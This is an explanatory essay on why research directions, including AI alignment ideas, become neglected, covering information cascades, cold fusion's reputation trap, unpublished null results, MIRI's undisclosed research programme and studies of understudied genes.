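Each player in the game pays to continue. A player with a good project eventually gets an encouraging result, while a player with a bad one never does. If one project is good, the others are more likely to be good too. Players see who leaves but not each other's results. Anyone who gets an encouraging result stays, and everyone else becomes more pessimistic as time passes. Each departure is therefore bad news for the others, because it shows that the player who left had no encouraging result.

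Suppose, for illustration, that several teams work on the same idea, which has an even chance of being good. If it is good, each team has a 10% chance per month of an encouraging result. A team with no encouraging result after six months should lower its estimate that the idea is good from 50% to about 35%. If it then sees another team leave after the same six months, its estimate should fall to about 22%, and after three such departures, to about 7%.

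These departures tend to come in waves. When one player leaves, the others who have had no success become more pessimistic and may want to leave immediately. But if they all left at once, their departures would reveal so much that any one of them would do better to wait a moment and watch. In equilibrium, each therefore leaves with some probability. Any further departures set off another round, and the wave ends when nobody leaves in a round or when nobody without a success remains.

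Four groups can abandon an idea within a few months of each other even if no single event discredited it. Each group could have been privately disappointed for a year until one departure prompted the rest. Their departures still count as evidence from four groups, because in this model a group that had a success would have stayed. In a cascade, by contrast, late followers add no such evidence.

Murto and Välimäki also found that when there are many players and they can react quickly, very few leave a good project too early. If the project is bad, they tend to leave too late, because seeing others stay encourages them. A large, active direction that empties out is therefore more likely to be bad than one that never attracted anyone. This conclusion is weaker for a direction with only three groups, and it fails if people leave for reasons unrelated to the direction's quality, such as the loss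 of a shared funder.

### Dropping an idea after seeing the same bad results

Researchers could try to avoid a cascade by sharing their evidence as well as their choices. This works in the cascade model because everyone receives a signal whether or not they take up the idea. But evidence about a research method comes mostly from people who use it, so if everyone stops, there are no new results to correct a mistake.

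The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied this problem in network models published in 2007 and 2010. In these models, scientists use whichever of two methods they currently think is better. They learn from their own results and those of colleagues they are in touch with. If a run of bad luck convinces all of them that the better method is worse, they all abandon it and never discover their mistake.

Suppose an old method succeeds half the time and a new one 60% of the time, though nobody knows the second figure. In the first five trials, the new method will succeed at most twice about 32% of the time. If everyone sees those five trials, they may all go back to the old method. If only a few people see them, others will go on testing the new method and may discover that it is better. In Zollman's models, communities with many connections could reach agreement faster but were more likely to agree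 on the wrong method.

Zollman wrote in a 2010 paper, quoted in Concept Cartography's *transient diversity*, that a mix of approaches should last long enough to keep people from discarding theories too quickly, but not so long that it prevents agreement. Either limited communication or stubborn starting opinions could preserve the mix. When both were present, disagreement lasted too long and the result was worse than with either alone.

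Later work limited the claim about connections. *In Epistemic Networks Is Less Really More* (2015) reports a replication with a wider range of settings, in which Zollman's original results did not hold when the gap between the two success rates or the size of the community changed. Zollman (2025) now writes that there is no unequivocal answer to whether more connections help, although he thinks models and experiments give robust answers once some particulars are fixed.

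So we can't conclude that alignment researchers dropped good ideas too early just because they all read the same forums. The models do give a newcomer a reason to check whether anyone kept collecting results after the first disappointments. If nobody did, the field's present agreement rests on those early results, however many people now share it.

### Rejection enforced by reputation

A cascade can form without anyone being punished for disagreeing. Bikhchandani and colleagues contrast cascades with conformity that depends on such punishment. A little new evidence can break a cascade, but it may have no effect when people avoid a topic to protect their careers.

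The philosopher Huw Price called this a "reputation trap" in a 2015 essay on cold fusion. Slashdot's *Cold Fusion and the Reputation Trap* quotes him as saying that people outside the trap avoid the subject for fear of falling in, while people inside it are already disreputable and cannot argue their way out. His essay relied heavily on the work of Andrea Rossi, whom the scientific community did not take seriously. But the mechanism he described can operate whether or not a particular claim inside the trap is true.

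Cold fusion became a public claim on 23 March 1989, when the electrochemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at the University of Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion on a tabletop. They had used a palladium electrode to pass an electric current through heavy water, which contains deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. They said that fusion in the palladium was producing usable heat.

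Many groups tried to reproduce the effect and most failed. By 1 May, physicists from the California Institute of Technology were attacking the claim at a meeting of the American Physical Society. In November, a US Department of Energy panel concluded that the reported heat was not convincing evidence of a useful energy source. It advised against special funding but favoured modest support for carefully focused experiments.

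Messinger, Metzler and Price (2026) argue in *Gatekeeping* that most of the failed replications were not replications at all, because Fleischmann and Pons had not published a full description of their method. Some of the three work in the field, and they openly say their history is incomplete and not impartial. In one of their examples, Fleischmann and Pons reportedly found excess heat in 10–20% of their electrodes, while a celebrated failed replication at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested just one. If 15% of electrodes work, testing one will miss the effect 85% of the time. A group would need to test 19 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

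Unreliability also makes a false claim harder to refute. Norman Ramsey, a Nobel laureate and co-chair of the government panel, pointed out that supporters could say any failed experiment had not worked for unknown reasons. Sceptics also had objections besides failed replications. The panel noted that the claim would require an entirely new nuclear process. Why Evolution Is True's *Cold fusion back in the spotlight (courtesy of Templeton)* (2015) also objects that nobody had detected the gamma rays that fusion should produce.

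The rejection therefore began with open arguments, some of them good. Later, people rejected the work mainly because of its reputation. In 1994 David Goodstein, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology with friends on both sides, described cold fusion as a pariah field. Refereed journals hardly ever published its papers, so outside experts rarely checked them. Researchers inside the field avoided criticising each other for fear of helping their opponents, so bad work flourished. The stigma had made it harder for outsiders to learn whether the rejection was correct.

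Goodstein also watched his friend Franco Scaramuzzi present new results to physicists in Rome in 1993. Scaramuzzi reported that later experiments had answered the main criticisms of the original work. The senior professors listened politely, but Goodstein thought they did not take in Scaramuzzi's argument, so their continued rejection was not a fresh assessment of the results.

In 2004, the Department of Energy asked eighteen reviewers to look again at the evidence for nuclear reactions at low energies. A third of them found it at least somewhat convincing. They were assessing a survey that researchers in the field had written, so this was hardly a neutral poll. But it shows that an outsider would have been wrong to take physicists' public silence for unanimous rejection.

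### What the re-examination found

Google began funding a new investigation of cold fusion in 2015 and kept it confidential until 2019. It spent about $10 million, according to *Google Funds Cold Fusion Research; Results Still Negative*. About 30 researchers from several institutions worked on a dozen projects, trying to create the conditions in which supporters expected cold fusion to occur. Their equipment included calorimeters, which measure heat.

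*Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion* (Berlinguette, Munday and colleagues, 2019) reports that its research teams found no evidence of the effect. This counts against the original claim, because the teams had money, modern equipment and strong reasons to publish a success. It is not decisive, because they also found the supposed conditions very hard to produce, and an experiment that never reaches the right conditions cannot show what would happen under them. Messinger and colleagues add that these teams, like those of 1989, had no complete method to copy.

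The programme was more productive in related science that did not depend on Fleischmann and Pons having been right. Berlinguette and colleagues reported new insights into metals containing a lot of hydrogen, and thought much interesting work remained. According to the University of Maryland's *Scientists Revisit Cold Case of Cold Fusion*, the programme had produced nine peer-reviewed papers by the time of the announcement.

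The European Union then funded two projects, starting in 2020 and worth almost €4 million and €5.7 million. One project's description cited Google's involvement. In 2022 the US government's energy research agency, ARPA-E, put about $10 million into eight projects. Funders became more willing to support the field even though the most prominent new evidence was a null result. This suggests that some of them had stayed away because the field wasn't respectable, and that Google's name helped make it so.

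In August 2025, *Nature* published an experiment by Curtis Berlinguette's group at the University of British Columbia, which had taken part in the Google programme. The group built a bench-top particle accelerator that fires deuterium ions at a palladium target. Some of the ions fuse with deuterium already in the metal. An electrochemical cell attached to the target forces in more deuterium, so an incoming ion is more likely to hit some. According to UBC Chemistry, one volt forced in as much deuterium as would normally take 800 atmospheres of pressure.

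The group's preprint, *Electrochemically-enhanced nuclear fusion of deuterium*, reports that the added deuterium raised the fusion rate by an average of 15%, with an uncertainty of two percentage points. The group counted neutrons, which are direct evidence of fusion. Earlier claims had often relied on excess heat, which is easier to attribute to the wrong cause.

The experiment shows that electrochemistry can affect the rate of a nuclear reaction in a metal, which is a legitimate subject for research. In *Has the case for fusion gone cold*, the science writer Philip Ball says that the result vindicates the team's argument for studying hydrogen in palladium whether or not cold fusion exists. The result does not support the 1989 claim, because the accelerator supplies the energy for the ions to fuse, whereas Fleischmann and Pons said that electrochemistry alone was enough. The experiment also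 produced no useful power. Nature Asia gives the output as about a billionth of a watt for an input of 15 watts.

The neighbouring work has continued. In August, Berkeley Lab (2026) advertised a method for producing fusion in deuterium-loaded metals by setting off the reactions with alpha particles from a radioactive source. The lab presents it as a controllable source of radiation.

### The case for stigma

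Sceptics can reply that stigma saves effort when the rejection was right. Most extraordinary claims are false, and nobody has time to examine them all. Researchers can avoid a topic with a bad reputation without each repeating the investigation. In 1990 David Lindley, an editor at *Nature*, wondered in print whether mockery would have ended cold fusion sooner. In a 2016 editorial, *New Scientist* was willing to let private investors take the risk but thought everyone else should leave the subject alone.

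The savings can be large. Suppose one of fifty discredited claims is true, and properly re-examining each claim costs $10 million, as Google's re-examination did. Checking them all to find the true one would cost $500 million. That would be well worth paying for a new source of clean energy, but far too much for a slightly better way to train a language model.

Price and his co-authors answer that when wrongly dismissing a claim would have very serious consequences, the claim should need less evidence to stay under consideration. *Risk and Scientific Reputation* (Price 2022) applies similar reasoning to scientists' warnings about catastrophic risks. This reasoning is sound up to a point, but high stakes justify pursuing a claim only if it is also probable enough, since otherwise anyone could demand attention by claiming higher stakes.

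The sceptics have the better case on the original cold fusion claim. In 2021, after committed supporters had worked on it for more than thirty years, ARPA-E said that the field still had no widely accepted experiment that anyone could repeat on demand. A physicist who decided in 1990 not to look for excess heat probably lost little.

But a clear published refutation would have saved most of the same effort, and researchers would have known which objection a new experiment had to address. Because the subject was ridiculed instead, they learned only to avoid it and had little reason to separate the doubtful claim about heat from ordinary questions about hydrogen in metals. A newcomer who comes across an alignment direction with a bad reputation should therefore find out which claim earned it, because the idea they want to work on may never have depended on that claim.

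## Negative results that never reach print

Journals rejected most papers on cold fusion, but researchers never even write up many failed studies. A study has a null result if it finds no effect or doesn't support its own hypothesis. Researchers may write up a null result but never submit it, or submit it and have it rejected. They may also find another way to analyse the data and publish the study as a success. This last outcome harms newcomers most, because it leaves false encouragement in the record rather than just a gap.

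### Rosenthal's file drawer

In 1979 the psychologist Robert Rosenthal gave finished but unpublished studies their usual name, the file drawer. He imagined a worst case in which none of the effects that researchers test for exist. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that strong less than 5% of the time, so about 5% of the studies would come out significant by chance. Journals would publish only those studies, and the other 95% would remain unpublished.

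Rosenthal also proposed a way to check how much a set of published studies has to fear from the drawer. Each study has a Z score, which is the number of standard errors by which its result lies above zero. To combine k studies, add up their Z scores and divide by √k. The combined result is significant if it exceeds 1.645. Now suppose that N more studies are hidden in drawers and that their Z scores average zero. They leave the sum unchanged but raise the divisor to √(k + N). Setting the combined result equal to 1.645 and solving for N gives:

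N = (sum of Z scores)² / 2.706 − k

The "fail-safe N" is the number of unpublished null studies that would make the combined result of the published ones non-significant. For ten published studies with an average Z of 2.06, it is 20.6²/2.706 − 10, or about 147, where 2.706 is the square of 1.645, the one-tailed 5% threshold for Z. That seems reassuring, since few fields have 147 unpublished null results for every ten papers.

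The main criticism, which the astrophysicist Jeffrey Scargle pressed in 2000, is that the hidden studies would not average zero. If there is no effect, all the studies together average zero. If journals publish the luckiest 5%, those average a Z of 2.06, and the rest must average slightly below zero, about −0.11. About 60 such hidden studies are enough to cancel the ten published ones, and in Rosenthal's worst case there would be 190. The formula therefore reassures readers even in the situation that worried Rosenthal.

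A quiet alignment direction usually has far fewer papers. If it has three, each with a Z of 2, the fail-safe N is only ten. Somebody can run a small experiment on a language model in an afternoon, so ten forgotten failures are easy to imagine. Many machine-learning papers don't report results that can be converted to a Z score, and for those it is more useful to ask how easily somebody could have run the experiment and forgotten about it.

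### Most null results stop before they reach a journal

Measuring the file drawer directly requires a list of studies drawn up before anyone knew their results. Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014), in *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, found such a list in a programme called Time-sharing Experiments in the Social Sciences. Researchers propose survey experiments to the programme, which accepts fewer than a quarter and runs those on representative samples of American adults. Every study had passed peer review before it began and was required to have a sample large enough to detect an effect.

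Franco and colleagues searched for papers reporting 249 experiments from 2002 to 2012. For more than 100 of them they found nothing, so they emailed the researchers. They ended up with usable information on 221 experiments. About 41% of these had strong results, meaning that the tests supported all or most of the hypotheses. Another 37% had mixed results and 22% had null results.

Roughly 60% of the studies with strong results appeared in journals, compared with 20% of those with null results. Most of the difference arose before any editor saw a paper, because researchers wrote up about 95% of the strong results but only 35% of the null ones. Among the studies they wrote up, about 63% of those with strong results and 57% of those with null results appeared in print, and Franco and colleagues found no significant link between results and publication at that stage.

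Twenty-six researchers explained in detail by email why they had not written up their null results. Fifteen thought nobody would publish the result, even if they found it interesting themselves. Nine had given the project lower priority and turned to other work. The other two had published papers supporting their original hypotheses after all, using smaller and less representative samples.

The researchers' fear of rejection looks exaggerated given how often null results were accepted when written up. But researchers may have chosen their clearest or most surprising null results to write up, so the rest might have been accepted less often.

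In Springer Nature's 2025 survey of more than 11,000 researchers, nearly all saw value in null results. Of those who had obtained some, about two-thirds had shared them in some form, but only about 30% had submitted them to a journal. People who answer a publisher's survey on null results probably care about the subject more than most, so the true figures may be lower. Much of the sharing outside journals happens in conversations and talks, which newcomers miss.

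Alignment researchers may write up their failures less often than the social scientists did, because many alignment experiments begin as side projects, while the social scientists had won a competitive award and had good data. But even if alignment researchers wrote up 35% of their failures, instead of the 20% assumed earlier, the chance that a newcomer could find a record of a failed project would rise only from about 8% to about 15%. A newcomer who initially saw a 50% chance that such a project existed, and then found no record of one, should lower that estimate to about 46%.

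### Failures that turn into successes

Drug trials show how a failed study can appear in the literature as a success. A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must report all its mid-stage and late-stage trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), so an outsider can compare the full list with what journals published.

In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) compared FDA records on 12 antidepressants with the published literature. The FDA had records of 74 trials and judged 38 of them positive. *Effectiveness of antidepressants*, a critical review, reports that all but one of those 38 appeared in journals. Another analysis of the data, *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, reports that 23 trials had unpublished results.

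American Medical News (2008) reported that 94% of the trials looked positive in the published literature, compared with 51% in the FDA's analysis. These figures imply that journals published 51 trials and presented 48 as positive. The FDA had judged only 37 of those 48 positive, so the other 11 were disappointing trials published as successes.

In a follow-up, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) examined 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. The FDA judged 15 positive, and journals reported all of them accurately. Journals reported seven of the other 15 (47%) as failures, compared with 11% of such trials for the older drugs.

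Six of the remaining eight trials were never published. The sponsor of the other two combined them in a single paper and used a different method of handling patients who dropped out, which produced a significant benefit. The abstract gave the combined result, while the separate results, neither of them significant, began on the fifth page of the results section.

Turner and colleagues also compared the drugs' average benefit in the journals with the average in the FDA's records. The journal average was too high by 0.10 standard deviations for the older drugs and by 0.05 for the newer ones. When the team counted only doses that the FDA had unambiguously approved, the excess for the newer drugs fell to about zero.

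The most likely reason for the improvement is that trials became harder to hide. From 2005, leading medical journals required researchers to register a trial before it started, and a 2007 law required many trials to be registered and their results reported. Lawsuits and bad publicity over antidepressants may also have helped. The improvement can't be due to the law alone, because the government had left more than $5 billion in fines uncollected.

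AI alignment has no equivalent of the FDA's list. A team might try a training method on eight tasks and write a paper about the two where it worked, and a reader would have no way to find out about the other six. So if a quiet direction has one or two encouraging papers and no follow-up, the original results may be weaker than they look, and others may have found this out when they tried to build on them.

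### Rivals who don't warn each other

The social scientists mostly stayed silent because a paper seemed more trouble than it was worth. A competitor can also gain by staying silent, which the economists Ufuk Akcigit and Qingmin Liu modelled in *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition* (2016).

"The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition", by Ufuk Akcigit and Qingmin Liu, models two firms racing to innovate, each of which can work on a risky research line or a safe one. The risky line may be a dead end. A firm that discovers this switches to the safe line and tells nobody, because it benefits if its rival keeps working in the wrong direction. The rival then spends time and money finding out what the first firm already knew.

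The secrecy that keeps some firms in bad directions too long also leads others to abandon good ones. A firm that is still working on the risky line cannot see whether its rival is also still trying or has found a dead end and left. The longer it hears nothing, the more reason it has to suspect that the rival has left, so it may give up on a line that would have worked.

The waste grows with the number of competing laboratories. Suppose five laboratories each need three months to discover the same dead end. By spending two weeks on a report, the first to discover it could save the other four a total of twelve months. The field would gain far more time than it lost, but the laboratory that wrote the report would save none itself.

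The model fits AI companies best where safety research overlaps with product development. A company that finds that a method of training on human feedback doesn't work may be happy to let competitors spend time discovering the same thing. The motive to withhold results is weaker for research that only makes systems safer, because an accident at one company can damage the reputation of all of them. Some companies do publish failures in safety research, as Google DeepMind did with a negative result on sparse autoencoders, a tool for interpreting neural networks. But even when a company gains nothing by withholding a result, someone still has to write it up and get permission to release it.

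Akcigit and Liu also studied a central scheme that gives firms an incentive to share their findings promptly. A funder of alignment research could run such a scheme by paying for reports of failure, since it pays twice when two of its grantees make the same mistake.

### What MIRI kept private

Organizations can keep research secret for reasons other than competition. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, stopped publishing most of its research because it thought publication could be dangerous and would slow the work down.

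In 2017 MIRI began a group of projects alongside its older work on agent foundations. Nate Soares (2018) outlined their aims in *2018 Update*. Today's neural networks learn by gradient descent, which improves a model through many small adjustments, and the result is hard to understand. MIRI wanted an alternative that people could understand and direct from the start. Its researchers were writing software to test their ideas, much of it in Haskell. Soares said they would not release the technical details any time soon.

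In the same post, MIRI announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay internal unless someone deliberately decided to release them, usually because they expected a particular safety benefit.

Soares gave several reasons. MIRI was in a hurry, and explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders took time. A better theory of how to build a controllable AI might also help someone build a more powerful one, and nobody could predict which insights would have that effect. Soares had also noticed that researchers who worried about the consequences of publishing tended to avoid whole areas of thought. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew the ideas would stay private.

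Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit researchers and raise money, since outsiders could not judge the work. It would get less useful criticism, and other researchers would lose the benefit of its insights. He also saw that outsiders might waste time rediscovering what MIRI already knew, but he was thinking of successful findings and did not discuss the possibility that outsiders would repeat MIRI's failures.

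For two years, little about the projects became public. Soares had written in 2018 that nobody involved expected the research to die soon. In December 2019, MIRI said it was making "steady progress", although it was disappointed with the concrete results. It kept publishing other work but warned readers that this did not represent its overall research, so anyone who judged MIRI's interests by its papers would have been misled.

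In December 2020, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* reported that the main project had "largely failed". Soares meant that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. Progress had been too slow for people who expected very powerful AI soon. Some staff were leaving, some were moving to other experiments, and others were still trying to rescue the project. Many, including Soares, still had some hope for the theory behind it.

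Soares did not know why the project had failed. He thought the team might have carried it out badly, the problem might be very hard, or the theory might be wrong.

MIRI's post was more candid than most organisations are about their failures. Outsiders learned from it that a serious team had spent about three years on the problem and that its leaders had lost confidence. MIRI spent just over $7.4 million in total in 2020, but did not say in the post how much of that went to the failed project. The post also left out which designs the team had tried, what the software did and where the work got stuck, so a researcher with a new idea for replacing gradient descent could not find out from it whether MIRI had already tried that idea.

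Later statements did not provide a technical account either. MIRI (2024) explained that it had been scaling back alignment research since late 2020 and 2021 and now concentrated on informing policymakers and the public, so it had even less reason to write one. In a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, a MIRI employee wrote that an ambitious research push had been the right bet but had resulted in "(essentially) nothing". The employee dated that push to 2020 and 2021, so an outsider cannot be sure it was the project that began in 2017.

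Fear of helping others build more powerful AI is a weaker reason for hiding a failure than for hiding a success, because a method that doesn't work gives a competitor little to use. But MIRI's staff had not agreed that the theory was wrong, and a useful account of the failure would have had to explain the theory. They could have released a list of approaches they had tried, without the reasoning behind them. Newcomers would then have known where to be careful, and anyone working on a listed approach could have asked for details in private.

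The 2018 policy did allow private sharing. Soares wanted MIRI to be able to choose who would see each finding, and mentioned other closed safety research groups as possible recipients. Sharing privately can prevent some repeated work, but it also widens the gap between what insiders and everyone else know.

### A failed idea or a failed attempt

Even researchers who can read a complete report face Soares's uncertainty. A failed attempt is good evidence against an idea only if the same researchers would probably have succeeded with a good idea.

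Suppose a newcomer gives an idea a 20% chance of being good, and a bad idea always fails. If a skilled team with enough time would make a good idea work 80% of the time, that team's failure lowers the estimate to about 5%. If a hurried attempt would make a good idea work only 10% of the time, its failure lowers the estimate to about 18%. A newcomer who hears only that "somebody tried it and it didn't work" cannot tell which estimate to use.

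MIRI's project falls somewhere in between. The staff were able and had several years, but the problem was very hard, and a workable theory might easily have needed longer. If a good idea had a 30% chance of showing enough promise in that time, the failure lowers the probability that the idea was good from an initial 20% to about 15%. Somebody who thinks MIRI was unusually well suited to the task should lower it further.

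A useful report of a failed machine-learning experiment gives not only the result but also the size of the model, the settings the researchers tried, and a check that the method worked on an easier problem where it ought to work. Without that check, readers may not be able to tell whether the experiment failed because of a bad idea or a programming mistake. Adding the check may take longer than the original experiment, which is one reason people who have lost interest in a project don't write it up properly.

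### Preregistration, workshops and a new journal

Some journals have removed the author's incentive to present failures as successes. In a Registered Report, researchers submit their question and method before doing the study, and the journal provisionally decides whether to publish without knowing the result. Turner and colleagues counted more than 300 journals that offered or required this format by late 2021, although few of the major medical journals had adopted it.

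In *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, Aaron Scher considered a registry where AI safety researchers would submit their plans, ideally linked to a journal that would guarantee to publish the results. Others could then see what people had already tried and avoid repeating it. Scher also thought that automated researchers might one day combine the results of many thousands of small experiments, far more than a person could read.

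Scher concluded that the full scheme was probably not worth building. Competent reviewers would have to check the entries, since a botched experiment provides almost no evidence about the method, and the best reviewers might have more important work to do. The registry would not cover private work. Obvious gaps in it might even lead novices to dangerous research, although Scher suspected that this argument was too broad, because it would count against any clear map of the field. The registry would also be of little use unless many researchers joined.

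His doubts seem justified for small exploratory experiments. A researcher may try five versions of an idea in a day and choose each one after seeing the last one's results, so filing a plan for every version would take longer than doing the work. Preregistration makes more sense for a large study that takes months and tests a definite hypothesis.

It also matters whether reporting is compulsory. The antidepressant records were complete because companies could not get approval without filing them. A voluntary registry would mostly attract careful people who might have reported their failures anyway. Franco and colleagues suggested that funders could penalise researchers who don't write up funded studies. A grant-maker in alignment could do this with little effort by holding back the last part of a grant until the researcher sends in a page or two on what happened. That would miss company work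 and unfunded side projects, but it would cover failures that now go unreported.

Scher preferred more modest measures too. He suggested that well-known researchers could publicly encourage others to publish negative results, and that funders could offer small grants for writing them up. The grants are more promising because they pay the person who does the writing.

Machine-learning researchers can already publish some negative results at workshops. Since 2020, the workshop series I Can't Believe It's Not Better has invited papers on promising ideas that gave disappointing results, and another series covers negative results in language processing. In 2025, I Can't Believe It's Not Better asked authors to investigate why a method had not worked as expected from the earlier literature. This makes the papers much more informative, but it excludes researchers who know only that a method failed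 and don't want to spend another month finding out why. A workshop paper also helps a researcher's career less than a paper at a main conference.

A peer-reviewed alignment journal, announced in 2026, may help newcomers learn of doubts about a result that specialists would otherwise share only in private. It plans to pay reviewers and to publish, with each paper, their short guide to its contribution and caveats. The journal will begin with foundational research, such as the theory of agents and formal safety proofs, because existing conferences serve that work badly.

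It will help less with publishing failed experiments. Its organisers have no plans yet to publish replications. When a reader asked whether it would accept experiments before the results were known, one organiser said this was probably a low priority. He expected foundational research to suffer less from publication bias than experimental psychology or economics, and compared preregistering such work to preregistering papers in numerical mathematics.

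That comparison is fair for a finished theorem, which is worth publishing whichever way it comes out, but less convincing for a theoretical programme that never reaches one. MIRI's project was largely foundational, and when it stalled it had produced nothing that fit the usual form of a paper. To record such failures, a journal would have to invite researchers to describe their approach, the obstacle they met and why they could not get round it.

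### Two papers a month

Researchers can also bypass journals and post a negative result on arXiv, the server where most machine-learning papers first appear. On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each person to two submissions per calendar month, in every subject. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, called this a stopgap. Monthly submissions had risen from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026. AI tools had made papers much easier to produce, and the volunteers who check submissions could not keep up.

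Gault (2026) reported that the server's complaints included "thin papers of narrow scope" and studies that authors had split into several papers. Many honest reports of failure are also thin and narrow. Someone who tests one method on one model and finds that it doesn't work may have only three pages to write.

The biologist Prachee Avasthi (2026) argued that the limit would discourage this kind of sharing, including of null results and analyses that lead nowhere. A rejected submission counts toward the limit of two, so authors have a reason to hold back anything a moderator might find too slight. The server also advises authors to submit work that is "complete, polished, and ready to be shared", and an abandoned project rarely fits that description.

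The limit of two papers a month should rarely stop anyone from submitting. Few people write more than 24 papers a year, and the limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so four colleagues who write together can submit eight a month. The blogger telescoper (2026) expected large collaborations to avoid the limit by having co-authors take turns submitting. A researcher working alone with AI agents is more likely to be affected, and one who has three papers ready will probably leave out the null result.

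Even then, the loss would be small compared with the number of failures that nobody writes up. If researchers write up 35% of null results, as in the social-science experiments, and the limit stops one in ten of those papers, the share that could appear falls to 31.5%. AI tools could easily offset that drop by making papers easier to write.

Two other changes may matter more to someone who wants to explain why an alignment direction failed. Since late 2025, the server has accepted position papers and review articles in computer science only if they have already passed peer review, and an essay on why several attempts at an idea went wrong could easily count as either. Since January 2026, new authors have also needed an endorsement from an established author; before that, an academic email address was enough. A newcomer who spends three months on a dead end and knows nobody in the field can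 still describe it in a forum post, which many alignment researchers would read, but a search of the academic literature might miss it.

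## Why sound ideas are left alone

Unreported failures explain some quiet directions. Others are quiet because nobody has tried them properly, and researchers have measured how this happens in several sciences. This is easier to measure with a list of everything scientists could have studied. Geneticists have such a list because they know nearly all the human genes that code for proteins, so they can count the papers on each gene and see which ones almost nobody studies.

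### Genes that were easy to study

In *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* (2018), Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues tried to predict the number of papers on each gene from the gene's own properties. They collected 430 physical, chemical and biological features for 12,948 genes, such as a gene's length and how abundant its protein is in cells. They fitted a model to 90% of the genes and used it to predict the number of papers on the rest. The predicted ranking had a correlation of 0.64 with the real one, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. Fifteen of the features were enough for a correlation of 0.61. Biologists already suspected that all fifteen affected how easily they could study a gene with traditional methods.

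An early start also mattered. The 16% of genes with published reports by 1991 accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015, about five times as much per gene as the rest. The model did best, with a correlation of 0.87, when it also used the number of papers on related genes in other species, such as mice. But this partly predicts popularity from popularity, since interest in a mouse gene tends to accompany interest in its human counterpart.

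The study's main weakness is that a gene's importance is hard to separate from how easy it is to study. Some of the fifteen features measure how well people tolerate mutations in the gene, and an essential gene may deserve more papers. Stoeger and colleagues found that the most-studied genes were three to five times more likely to show signs of importance, such as a link to a human trait in large genetic surveys. These genes received about thirteen times as much attention as the least-studied genes. The extra attention looks out of proportion, but nobody knows how much more an important gene should get.

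Individual genes provide clearer evidence of neglect. The gene C1orf106 has the second-strongest genetic association with ulcerative colitis, yet nobody had followed this up until shortly before the 2018 study. About 27% of genes had never been the subject of a full paper. Data that could help plan an experiment already existed for 83% of these, so a lack of tools no longer explained the neglect.

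A later study, *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, looked for where researchers drop these genes. Experiments that test thousands of genes at once often pick out little-studied ones, but researchers then focus on the familiar genes when they summarise and write up the results, and later studies do the same. Evidence for an overlooked idea may therefore already be in the results of an earlier study.

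The same thing seems to have happened early in the COVID-19 pandemic. *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns* reports that researchers had ignored genes that genome-wide data linked to the disease, unless those genes were already well studied. It was too early to tell how important the ignored genes were, or whether anyone had begun work on them.

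### What risky projects pay

Researchers may know about an overlooked idea and still avoid it because their careers depend on publishing steadily. *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2013) studied this in biomedical chemistry, using about 6.5 million abstracts and linking any two chemicals that appeared in the same one. From 1983 to 2008, 85.8% of the links repeated earlier ones, 12.4% joined two known chemicals for the first time, and 1.8% involved a chemical new to the literature. These shares hardly changed, although the number of possible new links grew from 22 to 188 times the number of known ones.

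Papers that only repeated known links received an average of 8.38 citations in their first three years. Papers with a new link received 11.00, and papers with a new chemical 12.90. For a chemist who wants as many citations as possible, a project on a new link is worth choosing only if it is at least 76% (8.38/11.00) as likely to produce a paper as a safe project on known links. For a new chemical, the figure is 65%. If nine in ten safe projects lead to a paper, about seven in ten projects on new links would have to do so. Foster and colleagues doubted that risky projects succeed that often.

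Ordinary citations therefore seem too small a reward for the risk. Scientists who had won any of 137 prizes had published on new chemicals more often than usual, so Foster and colleagues suggested that the hope of similar recognition leads others to take risks. But counting only three years of citations would miss the rewards of an idea that took ten years to catch on.

*Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015), UChicago Medicine's announcement of the published version of the study, said that scientists were six times more likely to do repeat research. The data do not show this, because they include only work that led to a paper. Suppose each project tests one link, and 90% of repeat projects lead to a paper but only 15% of new ones do. Chemists who attempted equal numbers of each would also publish six repeated links for every new one.

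Chemists may therefore try new links much more often than their papers suggest and leave the failures unpublished. Many of the links missing from the literature would then be ones that chemists had tried and quietly rejected, though an outsider would see them as neglected opportunities. Foster and colleagues acknowledge that they could not observe failed projects.

### When a leading scientist dies

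An eminent researcher can keep other people out of a field, perhaps without meaning to. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) studied what happened after 452 leading life scientists died while still active in research. It used an algorithm that groups papers by content to identify 3,076 narrow subfields in which these scientists had worked, and compared those with 31,142 subfields of similar scientists who had not died.

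After a star scientist died, their former co-authors published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield, relative to the comparison group. People who had never written with the star published 8.6% more, and most of the increase came from scientists who were new to the subfield. These newcomers worked on its usual questions but used more recent ideas from outside it. Among papers by people who had never written with the star, the number in the top 1% for citations rose by about 38%, while the number in the bottom quarter did not rise.

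Few of the stars could have blocked outsiders directly. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on US National Institutes of Health panels that reviewed grant applications, and another three edited journals. The effect was larger after the deaths of the most-cited stars, so Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge such prominent people. Outsiders also seemed less likely to enter subfields whose members mostly wrote with each other, or where the star's co-authors held much of the funding, but these differences were less certain.

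Even so, the average effect was modest. Outsiders published about 109 papers after the star died for every 100 they would have published had the star lived. All the subfields had been active beforehand, so the study does not show that a dominant researcher can make a direction inactive. The newcomers did not publish more overall, because they did less work elsewhere. Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying their results to sciences organised differently from the life sciences.

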